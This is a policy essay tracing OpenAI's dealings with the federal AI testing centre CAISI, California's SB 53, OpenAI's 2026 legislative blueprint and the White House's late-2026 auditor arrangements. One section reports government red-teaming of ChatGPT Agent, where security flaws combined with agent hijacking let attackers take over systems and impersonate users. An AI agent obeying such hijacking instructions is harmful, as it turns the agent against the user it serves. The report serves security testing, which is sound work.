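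The word "safety" disappeared from the name and the list of tasks. Testers were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which leaves less room for more speculative dangers, such as a model escaping human control. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never been able to limit anyone, so he seems to have used "standards" to mean restrictions, as Cruz had.

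The department also gave CAISI new duties: to serve as industry's main government contact for testing, compare American AI with foreign systems, look for back doors in the foreign ones, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. OpenAI had asked for much of this in March, when it proposed a single "front door" to the government. The overlap doesn't prove that the company influenced the decision. The department could not grant OpenAI's most important request, protection from state laws, because that needed Congress.

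Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped organize the October 2024 letter that OpenAI signed, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao was right about the priorities, but voluntary testing continued, and OpenAI kept working with the testers.

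### The letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI then sought to use its agreement with CAISI to comply with state law. In August 2025, California's legislature was considering SB 53, a bill to make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. On 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat some frontier developers as compliant with the state's requirements. A developer would qualify by entering "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency or by signing a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

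OpenAI had a CAISI agreement and had just announced that it would sign the EU code, so it would have qualified by either route. The EU route is more demanding, because the code explains how developers can meet duties under a binding law, the AI Act. The CAISI agreement had no pass mark, so under Lehane's proposal a company could have satisfied California by agreeing to tests, whatever the results.

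Lehane argued that state rules would duplicate federal and European ones, and that CAISI could run tests requiring secret information and national security expertise that no state has. He also said that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain if those laws slowed their American rivals. His point about expertise is a good reason to leave tests for weapons risks to federal officials, but a weaker reason to excuse a company from publishing a safety plan, which a state can require without access to secret information.

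The praise for Europe's code seems inconsistent with Altman's testimony three months earlier, when he told senators that European rules delayed new products. But a company that has to follow those rules anyway saves money if California accepts the same paperwork.

In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) said the country must "set clear national standards" or risk a patchwork of state rules, and cited Altman's testimony as proof of its consistency. Altman had asked for a single federal framework. But the post used "standards" to mean rules that would replace state laws, whereas Cantwell had asked him about the kind NIST works on. California enacted SB 53 the next month without the broad exemption Lehane wanted.

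### What CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent

In September OpenAI published its best evidence that government testing was useful. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and other software for a user. The testers had early access and later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

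At first CAISI's testers thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following the wrong instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. The testers had used ChatGPT Agent to help find its own weaknesses.

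Britain's AI Security Institute tested a different set of protections, meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to cause biological harm. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led the company to change the product or how it trained its safety filters. OpenAI had given the institute unusual access, including versions of its models without some safeguards.

Government experts found a serious flaw that OpenAI's own testing had missed in a product already on sale. They had no standard for agent security to work from, but OpenAI expected such work to lead to "a range of new best practices". These details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting its partnership with CAISI as a success, but NIST confirmed that CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic had led to concrete security improvements.

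### The October 2025 submission

On 27 October OpenAI wrote again to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, mostly about electricity for data centers. In the last part of the submission, Lehane (2025) made an argument about timing that was close to Altman's. He wrote that standards for frontier models were "still nascent" and that federal regulations "should not outpace consensus-based standards".

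Lehane still wanted Washington to speed up the development of standards by encouraging more companies to work with CAISI. In return, they would get legal protection, including preemption of state laws on frontier model safety. He also asked for more staff and technical resources for CAISI, an annual report on its testing and standards work, and closer cooperation with industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Under his proposal, sensitive technical data that companies volunteered would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

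He also asked the government to give standards more legal weight. He wrote that future federal rules should refer to consensus standards and offer "safe harbors" (protection from liability or penalties) to companies that comply with recognized ones. He also wrote that NIST should develop a "presumption of adequacy" for its AI Risk Management Framework, so that regulators could treat companies following it as having met their core legal duties. The framework would remain voluntary, but following it would become a legal defense. NIST's wording would then matter much more to companies than it had in May.

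### The 2026 blueprint

OpenAI went much further on 2 June 2026 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal legislation. It argued that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments" and wanted Congress to establish CAISI permanently, with enough money and authority to test frontier models, "develop safety standards" and certify private assessors. CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior Cabinet official.

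Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the law would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. The process would work as follows:

1. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards, and the risks that remained.
2. It would recommend ways to reduce those risks, but could not "approve or block deployments".
3. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.
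4. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for lack of staff or computers or for any similar reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Companies would also have to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire independent auditors every year. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had gone through a recognized safety evaluation. In return, Congress would override state laws aimed at "the same frontier safety risks". OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism" because Congress would copy the main features of laws developed by California, New York and Illinois into a single national law that replaced those state laws.

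The same day, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set up a voluntary program concerned with cyberattacks. OpenAI called it "another important step forward" in its post *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), but OpenAI's own plan was quite different.

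| | Executive order | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
| Who leads | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA | CAISI |
| What they test | Cyber capabilities, with classified benchmarks | Capabilities, safeguards and remaining risks |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners | A deadline that Congress would set |
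| Power to block release | None | None |

Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the White House added the commerce secretary to the consultations after an earlier draft, and cut the access period from 90 days to 30. The order rules out using the program to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

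Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, preferred OpenAI's arrangement. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Ball argued that a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified tests was less likely to turn into a licensing authority than a secret process. A company will find it hard to contest a judgment if it cannot see how officials reached it. So a compulsory test at CAISI might leave developers freer than a voluntary one under the NSA, if NSA officials came to expect companies to wait for their agreement.

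### Would a compulsory evaluation matter?

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology thought the evaluation was much weaker than it sounded. In her markup of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) wrote that "mandatory" had become "closer to 'advisory'", since the company could ignore CAISI's advice. Publishing the findings would put pressure on a developer, and the blueprint would preserve some liability for severe harms, but neither would undo a catastrophe after a dangerous model had been released.

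She objected most to the deadline, because it would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busiest. She thought the budget implied by a draft House bill, roughly $100 million a year, might not be enough for CAISI to compete with AI companies for experts and build secure computing facilities. She suggested a limited extension when CAISI ran late, instead of automatically allowing release.

Without a deadline, an underfunded agency could delay models indefinitely, and the evaluation would become the prior approval that Altman had opposed. Khan's extension would solve most of that problem while giving the testers a chance to finish. OpenAI's version of the deadline puts nearly all the risk of government delay on the public.

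Mowshowitz worried less about CAISI's lack of a veto. If a test revealed something alarming enough, he expected the government to act with or without specific legal authority, and the major laboratories to cooperate. That is plausible for an obvious emergency, but less reassuring when experts dispute the finding, because a company could then more easily release its model anyway.

Eight days after OpenAI offered its plan, Anthropic offered a stricter one. Khan describes it as a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's plan is much closer than OpenAI's to the airliner comparison Altman made at the hearing.

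Khan also asked who would write the tests. OpenAI wanted CAISI to work with frontier developers, academics and other agencies to develop ways of measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Developers would also supply some of the measurements. Khan accepted that CAISI needed their knowledge, but warned that a neutral law relying on industry's benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime". She proposed that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. OpenAI's plan neither requires this nor rules it out.

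### Lehane's July statement and Altman's forum

By July the administration was already testing models for cyber risks but had not finished the framework that the June order called for. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, complained that neither "an undefined federal process nor a patchwork of state laws" would produce a coherent system. He wanted the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced models and to strengthen CAISI for that purpose. He wrote that CAISI could help prevent harm "before it occurs", instead of leaving the country to rely mainly on accountability afterward. This is a strong argument for testing before release, but it fits poorly with a plan that lets the developer release the model regardless of the results.

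Lehane was friendlier to state laws than he had been a year before. Until Congress acted, he wanted other states to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois on safety plans, incident reports and independent audits. Together these laws would amount to a national standard. But he did not want states to conduct technical reviews or manage national security risks.

He also quoted Altman's proposal, made in the *Financial Times* after a G7 meeting, for "a US-led international forum that establishes accepted standards". The forum would assess AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". It resembles the "tech NATO" Cantwell had described at the hearing, with access to American AI as the reward for joining. Such standards would carry more force than NIST's usual voluntary ones, because anyone who ignored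 them could lose that access.

### Standards without CAISI in late 2026

The federal government has not built the system that OpenAI proposed. Congress has not made CAISI's evaluations compulsory, and CAISI looks less ready for the job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. OpenAI had wanted White House help with staffing and resources, but also wanted CAISI to give policymakers "independent technical advice".

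The administration has relied on the companies instead. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

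On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the White House's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each will form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 January 2027 the companies must have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

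Reuters reported no role for NIST or CAISI in writing or checking these standards. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. If so, six companies could meet the deadline with six different standards, and their auditors would have no common standard to apply.

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton might let companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. That would be close to the order Altman recommended in May 2025, with industry going first. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but that companies need to collaborate with the government and others to ensure safety and public trust.

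### Growing capabilities or state laws?

OpenAI says it moved toward compulsory testing because of the technology. In the blueprint it described "early signs" of recursive self-improvement and growing concern about cyberattacks, biological misuse and model autonomy. It warned that existing institutions were not equipped for what was coming. Others reached similar conclusions at about the same time. The White House, which prided itself on cutting regulation, set up its own testing program, and Anthropic asked for stronger powers than OpenAI did. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have invented the danger to win a favorable law.

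But growing capabilities do not explain why OpenAI originally wanted to override state laws. It had asked for that in March, August and October 2025, offering only voluntary cooperation in return. In the August letter and the October submission, Lehane justified the request mainly by the burden of inconsistent rules and the need to compete with China, not by any new danger from AI.

By 2026, state legislation had also given OpenAI a reason to offer more. SB 53 was in force, New York had its own law and Illinois was close to having one. Many of the duties in the blueprint came from those laws, so OpenAI would give up little by accepting them nationally. The main addition was the compulsory CAISI evaluation, which is also the part that growing capabilities explain best. OpenAI had also become stricter on liability. In October it had requested safe harbors for companies that followed recognized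 standards. It now opposed "blanket safe harbors", though that wording leaves room for narrower ones.

OpenAI's case for a single law is partly sound, because conflicting rules cost money and federal agencies have secret information that states lack. Its concern for start-ups is less convincing, because SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

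Even sympathetic critics distrusted the exchange. Mowshowitz thought the blueprint was far better than he had expected and liked its preference for CAISI over the NSA. But he feared that Congress would weaken the state rules further, that the administration would enforce them selectively or not at all, and that Congress might never return to the subject. He wanted any preemption to cover only what the federal law addressed. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, was also very wary of giving up state laws.

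Khan was concerned that the country could lose working state rules before it had a working federal system, because Congress can cancel state laws in a day, whereas CAISI may need years to develop reliable tests. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean either that Congress has passed the law or that CAISI is able to carry it out. If OpenAI accepted the second meaning, its proposal would keep state laws in force until the evaluations were running, and there would be much less reason to suspect that it wanted CAISI mainly to avoid state regulation.
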